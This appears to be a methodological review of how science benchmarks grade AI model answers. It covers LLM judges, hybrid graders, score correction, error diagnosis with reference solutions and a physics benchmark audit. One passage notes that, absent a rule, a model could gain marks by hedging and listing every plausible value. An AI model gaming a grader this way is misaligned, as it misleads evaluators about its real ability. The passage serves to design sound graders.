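Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *ScienceArena* for 12 of 13 recent science olympiads, with the official marking schemes as rubrics. The exception was the biology olympiad, which has fixed answers that a program can mark. For each part of a problem, the judge receives the question, the official answer, the worked solution, the rubric and the model's response. It gives a mark for each criterion, with evidence from the response, and a program checks that the marks add up and don't exceed the maximum.

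To calibrate the judge, olympiad medalists marked the answers of five models to the 2025 international physics and chemistry exams, with two medalists working together on each exam. Two judge models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within one point of the medalists' total for every model on both exams, which are marked out of 30 and 60. Agreement on individual parts was looser:

| Judge | Exam | Average error, as a share of the marks for the part | Correlation with medalists |
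|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemistry | 7.5% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Physics | 9.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Chemistry | 13.8% | 0.87 |

The physics exam has 40 marked parts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were off by an average of 0.066 points per part. If every error had gone in the same direction, the total would have been wrong by 2.6 points. The totals agreed closely partly because generous and harsh marks cancelled out, so the judge is more reliable for ranking models on a whole exam than for deciding whether a single answer is right.

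The agreement may also be lower on new exams. Zhao and colleagues reached it only after adding the experts' reasoning to the judge's materials and writing special rules for known difficult cases. They don't report holding back any medalist-marked answers from this process. Because the medalists marked jointly, we also can't tell how far two of them would have differed if they had worked alone.

The medalists' comments helped define what counts as a valid alternative. The medalists gave GPT-5 credit on some drawing tasks because it described the correct picture unambiguously in words, but gave no marks for chemistry answers that used the right terms without identifying a specific molecule. Based on these comments, the judge's instructions are to credit only explicit claims it can check and never to fill in a missing structure. A later step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can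 still earn marks if the response states the mistaken result clearly.

### How model graders go wrong

Judges were still lenient when given explicit instructions. Zhao and colleagues had four judges mark 50 chemistry responses that depended heavily on molecular structure, then compared their marks with the experts'. Three judges gave at least half a point too much on five, eight and nine responses respectively, and the fourth did so on 21. The researchers describe all four as close to the experts, but a judge that overmarks 42% of the hardest answers would reward models for sounding plausible.

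A language model judge can give the same answer different marks on different runs. Six judges each marked one model's answers to the 2026 physics and chemistry exams three times. The marks differed between runs on 3 to 9 of the 91 parts, depending on the judge. The marks were fairly stable, and testers can reduce the variation further by averaging several runs, though this won't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

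Replacing the judge had a larger effect. These are the average totals that four of the judges gave to the same answers, which came from Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Judge | Physics (out of 30) | Chemistry (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.75 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.25 | 57.1 |

The physics score for the same answers varied by 1.5 points, or 5% of the total, across the four judges. Two further judges, which received descriptions of the problem images instead of the images, gave lower totals in both subjects. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own answers the highest physics mark of the four judges but the lowest chemistry mark, so these results don't show that it consistently favoured its own work. Scores from different judges are not comparable at this level of detail, so a benchmark that changes its judge should regrade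 the old responses.

A grading model's accuracy can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In their tests of SCI-Verifier, Zheng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with one adapted from xVerify. On the VerifyBench-Hard test set, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 88.7% to 75.4%. For gpt-oss-20b, the new prompt lowered accuracy by 6 points on that set but raised it by 8 points on the researchers' own test set. SCI-Verifier's accuracy changed by less than a point on both, which is a practical advantage of training a model for the task.

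When a response contains several answers, graders make mistakes by accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The PHYSICS grader accepted "1.5, A" for a thickness of 2.1661 cm, although neither part is correct. It rejected "4/5, −1/2" where the reference was 0.8 s and −0.5 cm. It also rejected 1,000,000 kHz because the reference was the letter C, which stood for the option 10⁹ Hz, the same frequency.

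A grader also needs a rule for a model that hedges, for example by giving both 463 and 926 MPa for the spring. Under the PHYSICS prompt, the grader uses a later answer if it clearly corrects an earlier one, and marks the response wrong if the final answer is unclear. Without such a rule, a model could gain marks by listing every plausible value.

### Checking a grader by hand

The best way to measure how often a grader is wrong is to have people mark a sample of the responses it will grade. The sample should include every type of answer and responses from every tested model, because models write their answers differently. At least two people who know the subject should mark the sample independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a third should settle any disagreements.

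Human marks need this care because people are inconsistent too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a looser task, choosing the better of two answers to a general question. The best models' judgments changed when the answers swapped places in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and people's judgments did in up to a third. Asking a model to write down its criteria first reduced its inconsistency by 16%. Checking an answer against a reference should be easier than choosing between two answers, but human markers would probably benefit from written criteria too.

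A table of the results should separate *false negatives*, which are correct answers the grader rejects, from *false positives*, which are wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy alone can make a poor grader look good, just as percentage agreement can. On one set of mathematics responses in the xVerify study, a rule-based checker was right 79.8% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 11.7%. Apparently most of the responses were wrong, so a checker could achieve high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything.

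Zheng and colleagues publish enough data to estimate how many errors their best hybrid grader made. Their test set has 1,172 answers that are equivalent to the reference and 1,066 that are not. The grader's accuracy of 95.9% means it made about 91 errors, only one of which was a false positive.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,172) | about 1,082 | about 90 |
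| Wrong answers (1,066) | 1 | 1,065 |

The grader accepted about 92.3% of the correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. These rates are rough because the published figures aren't fully consistent. The rules alone reportedly scored 38.6%, which is lower than the 48% that rejecting every answer would score on this set, even though they can't have accepted more than one wrong answer if the full hybrid accepted only one. The accuracy figures may come from a slightly different set, or count unreadable answers as errors.

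### Correcting a score

With both error rates, a tester can estimate what a model would have scored with perfect grading. Let p be the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score q includes accepted answers of both kinds:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Correcting o3's score of 58.9% on PHYSICS with the rates above gives (0.589 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 64%. That is probably too high, because the grader was tested on deliberately awkward rewrites. The accuracy of a correction depends on how closely the hand-marked sample matches the responses in the benchmark.

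Suppose instead that two people mark 300 responses drawn at random from the benchmark's own results. They find 200 correct and 100 wrong, and the grader accepted 190 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Then s is 0.95 and f is 0.08. If these rates hold for both a strong and a weak model, the corrections are:

| | Measured score | Corrected score | 95% margin due to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
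| Strong model | 70% | 71.3% | ±3 points |
| Weak model | 30% | 25.3% | ±5 points |

False negatives slightly lower the strong model's score, while false positives raise the weak model's score by more because it gives more wrong answers. Correcting for both widens the gap between the models from 40 points to 46. But the correction to the strong model's score is smaller than its margin of error, so 300 responses are too few to justify it. Halving the margins would take about 1,200 responses. When the grader makes this many mistakes, the time may be better spent reading the mistakes and improving the prompt or the rules, then marking a new sample to measure the result.

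The error rates can also differ between models, as they evidently did for o3 and R1 with the rule-based grader. If two models score so close together that a correction could change their order, each needs its own sample of marked answers. With a hybrid grader, most of the marking should go to answers that reached the language model, because the rules rarely accept a wrong answer. The tester then has to weight the results by each group's share of the full set.

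### What to publish

Others can repeat the grading only if they have everything that went into it:

- the name and exact version of the grader model, its settings, and preferably weights that anyone can download
- the full prompt, including any rubric, and the code that extracts answers, applies the rules and decides what goes to the model
- every response in full, with the grader's raw output and final verdict, and a note of whether the rules or the model decided it
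- the hand-marked sample, the markers' instructions and their individual marks before they settled disagreements
- the table of errors for each tested model, and both the measured and the corrected scores

The stored responses are the most important of these. They let a later researcher run a new grader on the same answers, even if the original is no longer available, and measure how much of any change in scores comes from the grader.

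## Using reference solutions to find where a model went wrong

A grader can determine that 655 MPa is the wrong answer to the spring problem, but not why a model gave it. The reference solution can help. It contains the line σ = √(2UE), so a response with √(UE) in the same place has dropped the factor of 2. Developers need to know the cause of an error to choose a remedy, which might be a reference book for a model that misremembers formulas or a calculator for one that makes arithmetic mistakes.

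This comparison is only straightforward if the model solves the problem the same way as the reference. A solver who has forgotten the spring formula can find the stored energy as the area under the stress-strain line, ½σε, and then replace the strain ε with σ/E. That derivation is correct, although its first line doesn't appear in the reference solution. Correct derivations can differ even though their final answers must agree, so a diagnosis has to distinguish an error from a different method.

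### MatSciBench's five types of error

For MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues read incorrect responses and identified five types of error. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the five standard models' wrong responses to text-only problems with reference solutions. The examples in the table are all from DeepSeek-V3.

| Type | What the model does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Misreads the question, drops a given fact or adds an assumption | Gives a reaction rate as a function of time instead of a single number |
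| Knowledge | Misremembers a law, formula or constant | Uses the wrong relation between the size of silicon atoms and the size of the crystal's repeating unit |
| Strategy | Takes an approach that can't reach the answer, or skips a necessary part | Averages atomic radii to find how much copper to add to platinum |
| Calculation | Makes a mistake in algebra, arithmetic or unit conversion | Loses a power of ten in a problem about crystal defects |
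| Hallucination | Invents data or physical relations | Makes up a formula for the oxidation of nickel |

Gemini could also choose "code implementation" for faulty programs or "other", which includes responses that turn out to be correct. It had to treat the reference solution as correct, read the response line by line and find the first point where the response's reasoning departs from the reference's. If several types fitted, it had to pick the one behind the earliest error or the one with the largest effect on the answer, though these can be different mistakes. Gemini returned only the number of the chosen type, so nobody can check its reasons.

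Knowledge and comprehension errors were the most common in all five models, ahead of calculation errors. Hallucinations were less common than the other types.

The researchers also tested whether two common techniques, self-correction and code execution, reduced these errors. For self-correction, the model answered, looked for problems in its answer and revised it. For code execution, it could write one Python program and use the output in its final answer.

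| Model | Accuracy with neither | With self-correction | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 68.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.1% | 64.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.9% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.7% | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.6% | 70.0% | 68.2% |

Writing code reduced calculation errors in all five models, but three became less accurate overall. This may be because some calculation errors became code errors, which the published breakdown leaves out. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 9 points. Reading a few dozen of its new failures would probably show whether its programs were wrong or it failed to use their output.

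Self-correction did not consistently reduce any type of error, and in most models it changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because the instruction to "find problems with your answer" was included even when the answer had none.

A third technique was web retrieval, which the researchers tested mainly on DeepSeek-V3. The model wrote a search query, summarised up to five results and added the summary to the question. To the researchers' surprise, retrieval did not reduce knowledge errors, but it did reduce comprehension errors. They suggest that the searches didn't reliably find correct information and sometimes led the model to hallucinate, but the extra context helped it understand the questions.

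### How far to trust the error labels

These findings depend on Gemini's labels, and the description of the method includes no comparison with human labels. Even the published examples, which should be among the clearest cases, give reasons to doubt Gemini's labels.

The copper and platinum problem is to find the percentage of copper by weight that would give the alloy a unit cell (the repeating block of its crystal) 0.390 nm wide. The reference solution averages the volumes of the two kinds of atom and gets 2.83%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged their radii and got 3.49%. Its error is labeled "strategy", and according to the published explanation, the approach can't work because it neglects the difference in mass and density. But averaging the dimensions of the two crystals is a standard approximation called Vegard's law, and the model did use the atomic weights to convert its result to a percentage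 by weight. With accurate dimensions for both metals, the same method gives about 2.7%, so "strategy" is the wrong label. The model's mistake was to use a rounded radius for platinum in a calculation that depends on a very small difference between radii.

The label on the comprehension example is also doubtful. The question gives two constants of a reaction and asks for its rate. The reference solution defines the rate as 1 divided by the time the reaction takes to reach its halfway point, a definition the question doesn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 used the ordinary meaning of a rate, the change per unit of time. It should have detected that the question gave no time to put into its formula, but it failed mainly because it lacked or didn't recall the textbook's definition, which is arguably a gap in knowledge. If a web search found the definition, as it might well, the result would count as a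 drop in comprehension errors. Labels like this one could account for some of the surprising effect of retrieval.

In the silicon example, the model calculated 8.55 atoms per nanometre along a diagonal of the crystal, four times the correct 2.14. It made two mistakes, and each doubled the result. The published explanation covers only the first, and correcting that one alone would give 4.27. A developer who counts only the first error in each answer therefore can't tell how many answers would become correct if the model stopped making errors of a given type.

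A test on a similar task suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash was a poor choice of classifier. For PhysReason, a physics benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the reference solution and asked it to find the first wrong step in each response. It found the right step only 33% of the time. But MatSciBench's solutions are much shorter, and a classifier can pick the right type of error without finding the exact step, so MatSciBench's labels may be considerably more accurate than that.

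Random mistakes by the classifier would hide differences between error types more than create them. If it labelled a third of the responses correctly and spread the rest evenly over the other four types, a true gap of 18 points between two types would shrink to 3, but their order would stay the same. Systematic confusion, such as labelling knowledge gaps as comprehension errors, can change the order. The broad finding that choosing and interpreting the physics caused more failures than arithmetic is plausible. The split between knowledge and comprehension errors and the effect of retrieval on each are much less certain. Two specialists could test the labels by independently classifying 200 wrong responses. If Gemini agreed with them about 80% of the time, the margin of error on that agreement rate would be 5 or 6 points.

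### Scoring each step in PhysReason

PhysReason breaks the diagnosis into smaller tasks that a language model can do more reliably. Its simpler score is the partial credit mentioned earlier, which depends only on the answer to each part of a problem:

score = Σ |sᵢ| × Cᵢ / Σ |sᵢ|

Here |sᵢ| is the number of steps in the reference solution to part i, and Cᵢ is 1 if a language model judges the answer to that part correct and 0 otherwise. If the reference solutions to three parts have one, one and two steps, a model that gets only the first two parts right scores 2/4, or 50%.

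The step-level score uses the notes attached to each reference step. The procedure has four stages:

1. For each reference step, a language model searches the response for the passage that finds the same quantity, such as the height from which a ball fell.
2. It compares the formula and the value in that passage with the reference. Each is worth half a mark, and the final score is the average over all steps.
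3. Any step with less than full marks counts as an error. The program finds the corresponding passages in the response and selects the earliest.
4. The language model assigns that error to one of seven types and explains it.

In the published example, a car waits while a line of children crosses a road 6 m wide at 0.5 m/s. The model divides the width by the speed and gets 12 s. But the line is also 6 m long, so the last child reaches the other side after 24 s. The procedure identifies the model's third step as the first error, labels it a mistake in analysing the physical conditions, and classifies the fourth step's error as carried over from the third.

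To test the procedure, the researchers marked 1,000 responses by hand, recording whether each answer was right and where the first error occurred.

| Method | Judges the answer correctly | Finds the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked directly | 87.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | 93.3% | 37.5% |
| PhysReason's procedure with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| PhysReason's procedure with DeepSeek-V3 | 99.4% | 98.0% |

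The same Gemini model went from 33% to 97%, so the structure of the task mattered far more than the strength of the model. Designers who already have annotated solutions can copy this with little extra work beyond running the model more often.

The procedure's weakness is that it requires every reference step to have a counterpart in the response. A correct response that takes another route may never calculate one of the expected quantities, and the missing step would then count as an error. This seems to have been rare, given the 98% figure, perhaps because examination problems tend to have a standard method. But the people who marked the responses may also have used the reference solution as their guide, in which case they would make the same mistake as the procedure.

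The procedure can also penalise one error several times. Suppose a response uses the right formula in all four steps but gets the first value wrong, and every later value depends on it. Each step then earns only half a mark, for a score of 50%. Examiners usually avoid this by *carrying the error forward*, which means accepting later values that follow correctly from the wrong one. With that rule, the response would score 3.5/4, or 87.5%. *PhysScope* (2026) similarly instructs its grader not to penalise one arithmetic error repeatedly.

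Step-level scores were higher than answer-level scores for every model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 73.3% by steps and 56.8% by answers. The researchers also say step scores separate models better on difficult problems, but the published figures show little advantage. On the hard problems, the best and worst models were 27 points apart by either measure. On the questions that mainly test knowledge, they were 47 points apart by answers and only 23 by steps.

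The most common errors involved applying theorems, understanding the physical process, calculating, and analysing the given conditions. This pattern is broadly similar to the one in MatSciBench. People have checked the error locations identified by the procedure behind these results, but that check did not cover the error types.

The researchers also used the diagnoses to help models correct themselves. When they gave R1 its earlier working and asked for a second attempt, its score on a 200-problem subset fell from 56.6% to 52.3%. When they also told it where its first error was and what caused it, the score rose to 58.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 46.5% to 42.8% without the diagnosis and rose to 51.6% with it. Much of the difficulty of self-correction therefore seems to be finding the mistake. But the diagnosis is based on the reference solution, so it may sometimes give away part of the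 answer.

### Representing a solution as a graph

A numbered list of steps doesn't show which steps depend on which. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents each solution as a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is an important formula, and each arrow runs from a formula to one derived from it. The graph leaves out routine algebra, and every formula in it must lead to a final answer.

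The grader extracts the formulas from a response and matches them with those in the graph. A matched formula earns credit for itself and for all its *ancestors*, which are the formulas it depends on directly or indirectly:

score = (matched formulas and their ancestors) / (all formulas in the graph)

Suppose a ball of mass m on a string of length L swings down from a height H, hits an identical ball at rest and sticks to it. The task is to find the tension in the string just before the collision and the energy lost in it. The solution has four formulas:

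```
A: speed before the collision, v = √(2gH)
├── B: tension, F = mg + 2mgH/L         (first answer)
└── C: speed after it, v′ = √(2gH)/2
    └── D: energy lost, ΔE = mgH/2      (second answer)
```

Suppose a model correctly writes C, the speed after the collision, but doesn't write A, the speed before it, and gets both answers wrong. It still gets credit for A, because C depends on A, so it scores 2/4, or 50%. A grader that counted only exact matches would give it 25%. One that gave credit for every step up to the last match would give it 75%, because it would also count B, the tension, which comes before C in the written solution but which the model got wrong.

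The method also gives credit for some alternative routes. A solver can find the energy lost from the balls' relative speed, without calculating C. If the result is correct, it matches D and also earns credit for A and C. But if this solver makes an error in the last line, only A matches and the score is 25%. Someone who followed the reference route and made the same error would get 50%. A different route therefore earns full credit only if it arrives at a formula in the graph.

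Another consequence is that a correct final answer earns credit for every step leading to it, so a response to a single-answer problem scores 100% if the answer is right, however bad the reasoning. The graph can be used to give partial credit for wrong answers, but not to detect a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancelled out. *PRIME* (2026) addresses this by having experts separately label whether the final answer is correct and whether the whole solution is sound.

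Zhao and colleagues prove that their scoring rule is "optimal" in the sense that it is the only rule that credits every matched formula, the ancestors of every credited formula, and nothing else. The proof doesn't show that the resulting percentage measures understanding. They also assume that a single later formula can justify an earlier one, which excludes cases where it takes two formulas together.

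Their grader matches formulas by rule. It first puts constants, variables and units into a standard form. To compare two equations, it picks one variable at random, gives the others random values, solves both equations for the chosen variable and checks whether the solutions agree. If they agree over several rounds, it accepts the equations as equivalent. This method would also match the two equations for the same circle discussed earlier, without an extra rule.

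The researchers report that the method agrees with experts' marks better than a language model judge or PhysReason's procedure. Building the graphs is the harder part. Language models rewrite the solutions as graphs, then programs and language models check them. If an arrow is wrong, every response that matches the later formula gets credit for a step it didn't need.

### Marking the model's own derivation

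Another option is to grade the model's own steps, whatever route it took. In *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, the grader divides the model's response into steps. A correct step scores 1, a step with the right idea but a slip or a missing condition scores 0.5, and a wrong or irrelevant step scores 0. The final answer still has to match the reference.

Scoring each step of a response for soundness is the fairest way to treat solutions that take a different route from the reference, but it is harder for the grader. The grader has to judge an unfamiliar derivation with little help from the reference, and in earlier tests, judging without a reference was less reliable than comparing with a known answer. The score can also depend on how finely the grader divides the response. If the step scores are averaged, one serious error lowers the score by 25 percentage points in a four-step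 response but by only 10 in a ten-step one.

A practical compromise is to compare each response with the reference first. A person or a strong model then needs to read closely only the responses that reach the right answer without matching the expected steps, or that depart from the reference without an obvious mistake.

### Giving the model part of the solution

The methods so far examine a response after the model has written it. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) also gave models parts of the solution to see what the models were missing. Their benchmark contains 449 university problems, 144 of them with images, along with instructors' solutions. GPT-mini split each solution into sub-questions with answers, and people checked the results.

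The researchers studied the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. They first asked it each sub-question separately, giving it the original problem and the correct answers to all earlier sub-questions, and it was right about 80–90% of the time. They then asked for the final answer with different kinds of help. The model did better when given sub-questions with their answers than when given the sub-questions alone. A single intermediate answer helped almost as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers.

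Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness is deriving correct intermediate results and keeping them correct through a long solution, rather than carrying out individual steps. The difficulty with intermediate results is well supported, since telling the model a result helped much more than telling it what to work out next. But the claim that individual steps are not the main weakness is doubtful. The instructors' solutions to the text problems that the model failed average 10.9 steps. If the model gets each step right 80–90% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a solution of that length without a mistake only 9–32% of the time. Ordinary mistakes in individual steps could therefore explain most of the failures, without any special difficulty in keeping track of results.

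The advantage of giving intermediate answers was largest for steps in the middle of the solution. If compounding errors alone explained the advantage, later answers would help most because they leave fewer steps to get wrong. The researchers suggest that the middle steps are the most error-prone because they combine several earlier results.

The model's solutions were also longer than the instructors', averaging 12.2 steps against 10.7 for text problems and 13.9 against 11.7 for those with images. The researchers see this as inefficiency that creates more chances for error. However, the published averages imply that on text problems the model used about 1.3 extra steps when it succeeded and 1.7 when it failed, which is a small difference. Instructors also tend to skip steps that their students will find obvious, so some of the extra length may come from the model writing out such steps.

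The length of the instructor's solution hardly predicted failure either. It averaged about 10.6 steps for the text problems the model solved and 10.9 for those it failed. Step counts would therefore have been a poor basis for difficulty tiers on this benchmark.

The same study shows that a full reference solution can make it harder to mark the final answer. Experts marked Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the 305 text problems, and the researchers compared three ways of grading them automatically:

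| What the grader compares | Accuracy | Wrong responses accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The full response with the full solution | 89.7% | 20.5 |
| The full response with the reference answer | 96.7% | 8.5 |
| The extracted answer with the reference answer | 98.0% | 1.25 |

A grader comparing a response with a reference solution can miss a wrong final answer if many of the intermediate steps are correct. Designers should therefore have the final answer graded first, without showing the grader the solution, and use the solution only to find where the response went wrong.

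### Rating the explanation as a whole

Some benchmarks rate the general quality of a model's reasoning instead of locating an error. *SciVQR* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,254 science questions with images, and 46% of the questions have expert solutions. For a sample of the questions with solutions, GPT-4o compares a model's reasoning with the expert solution and scores the reasoning out of 10 on each of five criteria: faithfulness to the solution, informativeness, redundancy, hallucination and missing steps. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a high redundancy score means little repetition.

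| Model | Accuracy | Faithful | Informative | Redundancy | Hallucination | Missing steps | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79.3% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 69.2% | 6.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

GPT-4o has a higher average mark than MiMo, although it answers fewer questions correctly. Its lead comes entirely from the marks for redundancy, without which MiMo averages 6.1 and GPT-4o 5.8. The comparison may also be unfair, because some models show all their working, including false starts, while others show only a tidy summary.

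The five marks contain less information than they seem to. For all nine models tested, the marks for faithfulness and missing steps are within 0.2 of each other, so GPT-4o was apparently scoring the same general impression twice. Faithfulness is also a poor criterion for problems with several valid solutions, because it measures agreement with the expert's method. Guo and colleagues say that the rubric is in line with human standards, but they don't support this by comparing GPT-4o's marks with people's. A developer may learn from such ratings that a model repeats itself, but not which step went wrong.

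### Writing solutions for diagnosis

Textbook solutions are written for students, who can fill in gaps and overlook misprints, but a grading program can't. One of MatSciBench's published examples concerns the energy around a *dislocation*, a line defect in a crystal, and asks for the ratio r/b, where r is a distance from the defect and b is a measure of its size. The reference solution correctly gives r/b as 0.15, but the step before gives (r/b)² as 0.23 when it should be 0.023. DeepSeek-V3 made a factor-of-ten error and answered 0.48, whose square is 0.23. A program that compared the intermediate values would mark this wrong response correct at that step, and mark a correct response wrong.

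Designers can avoid such problems by turning each solution into a short list of results that a grader can check. The copper and platinum solution might look like this:

| Step | Result to check | Depends on | Also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the volume of the unit cell | 0.0593 nm³ | – | An atomic radius of 0.1379 nm |
| 2. Relate the cell's size to the composition | The average volume per atom lies between those of copper and platinum, in proportion to their shares | – | Vegard's law |
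| 3. Find the share of atoms that are copper | 8.3% | 1, 2 | 7.8%, from Vegard's law |
| 4. Convert it to a percentage by weight | 2.8% | 3 | 2.7%, from Vegard's law |

The "depends on" column lists the arrows of a graph, and the grader uses it to decide when to carry an error forward. With the last column, the grader would accept DeepSeek-V3's method in step 2 and find the error in step 3, where the rounded radius gave 10% instead of 7.8%.

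*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) gives a useful standard for each entry in a reference solution. The entry should cover one thing, be independently checkable, and refer to a definite physical quantity, condition or law. For example, "uses conservation of momentum for the collision" meets this standard, but "sets up the problem correctly" is too vague. The solution should also record any convention that the question leaves out, such as the definition of a reaction rate, though it is often better to add the convention to the question.

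The best way to find alternative routes is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the reference. If the two solutions differ and both are right, the designer can add the second route to the table. Some routes will still be missing, so the marking instructions also need a general rule for routes not in the table. The human markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gave full credit to valid alternative methods if the response showed enough reasoning.

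Preparing reference solutions takes time, so it makes sense to start with a few hundred items spread across the fields and difficulty tiers. A program should recalculate every numerical step in these solutions. Specialists should then mark the first error in a sample of model responses, including some that take unusual routes. The designer can compare their marks with the automatic diagnosis before using it on the remaining responses.

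## Checking the benchmark before trusting its scores

In an *audit*, specialists re-examine a benchmark's questions, reference answers and grading to learn why a model lost each mark. Ansari and colleagues, a team of physicists based mainly at Yale, audited six physics benchmarks in September 2026. They found that the model was at fault in only a small minority of its apparent failures.

### How the physics audit worked

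The audit centred on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. For four benchmarks, the researchers ran the model to select cases and reviewed only the questions it failed in those runs. For the other two, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them.

| Benchmark | Starting set | Rule for review | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 random undergraduate problems | Failed the only attempt | 22 |
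| PRISM-Physics | 100 random text-only problems | Failed the only attempt | 74 |
| PHYBench | The 100 problems with public solutions | Failed all five attempts | 56 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many subjects | Failed all five attempts | 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory | All | 50 |
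| CritPt | 70 expert-written research-level challenges | All that the team had specialists for | 56 |

Each case received one of three labels:

- A *model error* is a wrong answer to a well-posed question with a correct reference answer.
- A *grader error* is a correct answer to such a question that the grader rejects.
- A *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or reference answer, such as an ambiguity or a missing assumption that solvers can't infer.

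When the benchmark and the model were both at fault, as when a model reasoned badly about an ill-posed question, the audit counted only the benchmark error. It therefore somewhat undercounts the model's mistakes.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question and outlined an approach before reading any reference solution. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so its reviewers derived their own. They repaired faulty questions, usually by adding an assumption or a convention, and excluded three that they could not repair. For the other four benchmarks, physics PhD students labelled the questions and the team excluded every faulty one.

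Many of the defects are easy to see once someone looks:

| Benchmark | Defect | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | The reference answer for a ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos θ is −√2 instead of 2 − √2 | Neither term can be negative, so the ratio can't be either |
| PHYBench | A long reference formula for a minimum speed always equals zero | Substitute some numbers |
| PRISM-Physics | The question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed | Try to solve it without the options |
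| UGPhysics | The reference answer is right only if a particle may not overshoot its resting position, which the question doesn't state | Ask a specialist for a counterexample |
| CritPt | The question doesn't define its spin operators, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four | Have two specialists solve it separately |

### What the audit found

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy before and after correction, averaged over four attempts. CritPt's score before correction is instead a five-attempt average published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

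| Benchmark | Questions | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
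| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | | | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. These percentages cover more than rejected answers, because the 51 benchmark errors in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt include defects in questions that the model may have got right. For the 250 rejected answers in the other four benchmarks, the final label was benchmark error in 143 cases, grader error in 95 and model error in 12.

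The reviewers often disagreed about the labels. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 answers and gave the same label to 140 of them, or 71%. Estimating chance agreement from the final labels gives a Scott's π of only about 0.46. But 34 of the 56 disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, so they don't affect the count of model errors. The other 22 were about whether the model was wrong. Even if it was wrong in all 22, it would have made at most 34 errors in the 250 answers, or 14%.

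The reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may still have biased them towards the same label, and 54 cases had only one reviewer. The main finding would hold even if a fair number of labels were wrong, but the exact count of 12 model errors might change.

### Separating the causes

Scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks, and simple arithmetic can separate some of them. Suppose a model scores s on N questions, and the d questions that the auditors later drop earned it nothing. Dropping them would raise the score to

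s × N/(N − d)

without any change in the grading or the model's answers.

| Benchmark | Before | After dropping questions, if they had scored zero | Reported after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100% (the formula gives 101%) | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |

On HLE-Physics, dropping 86 questions could explain the whole rise in the score. It would do so if the model had earned about 5% of the marks on those questions and did no better on the rest than before. The corrected score doesn't show how well the model would do on repaired versions of the 86. If it solved half of them, its score on all 202 questions would be about 66%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved a question correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so half may be too low.

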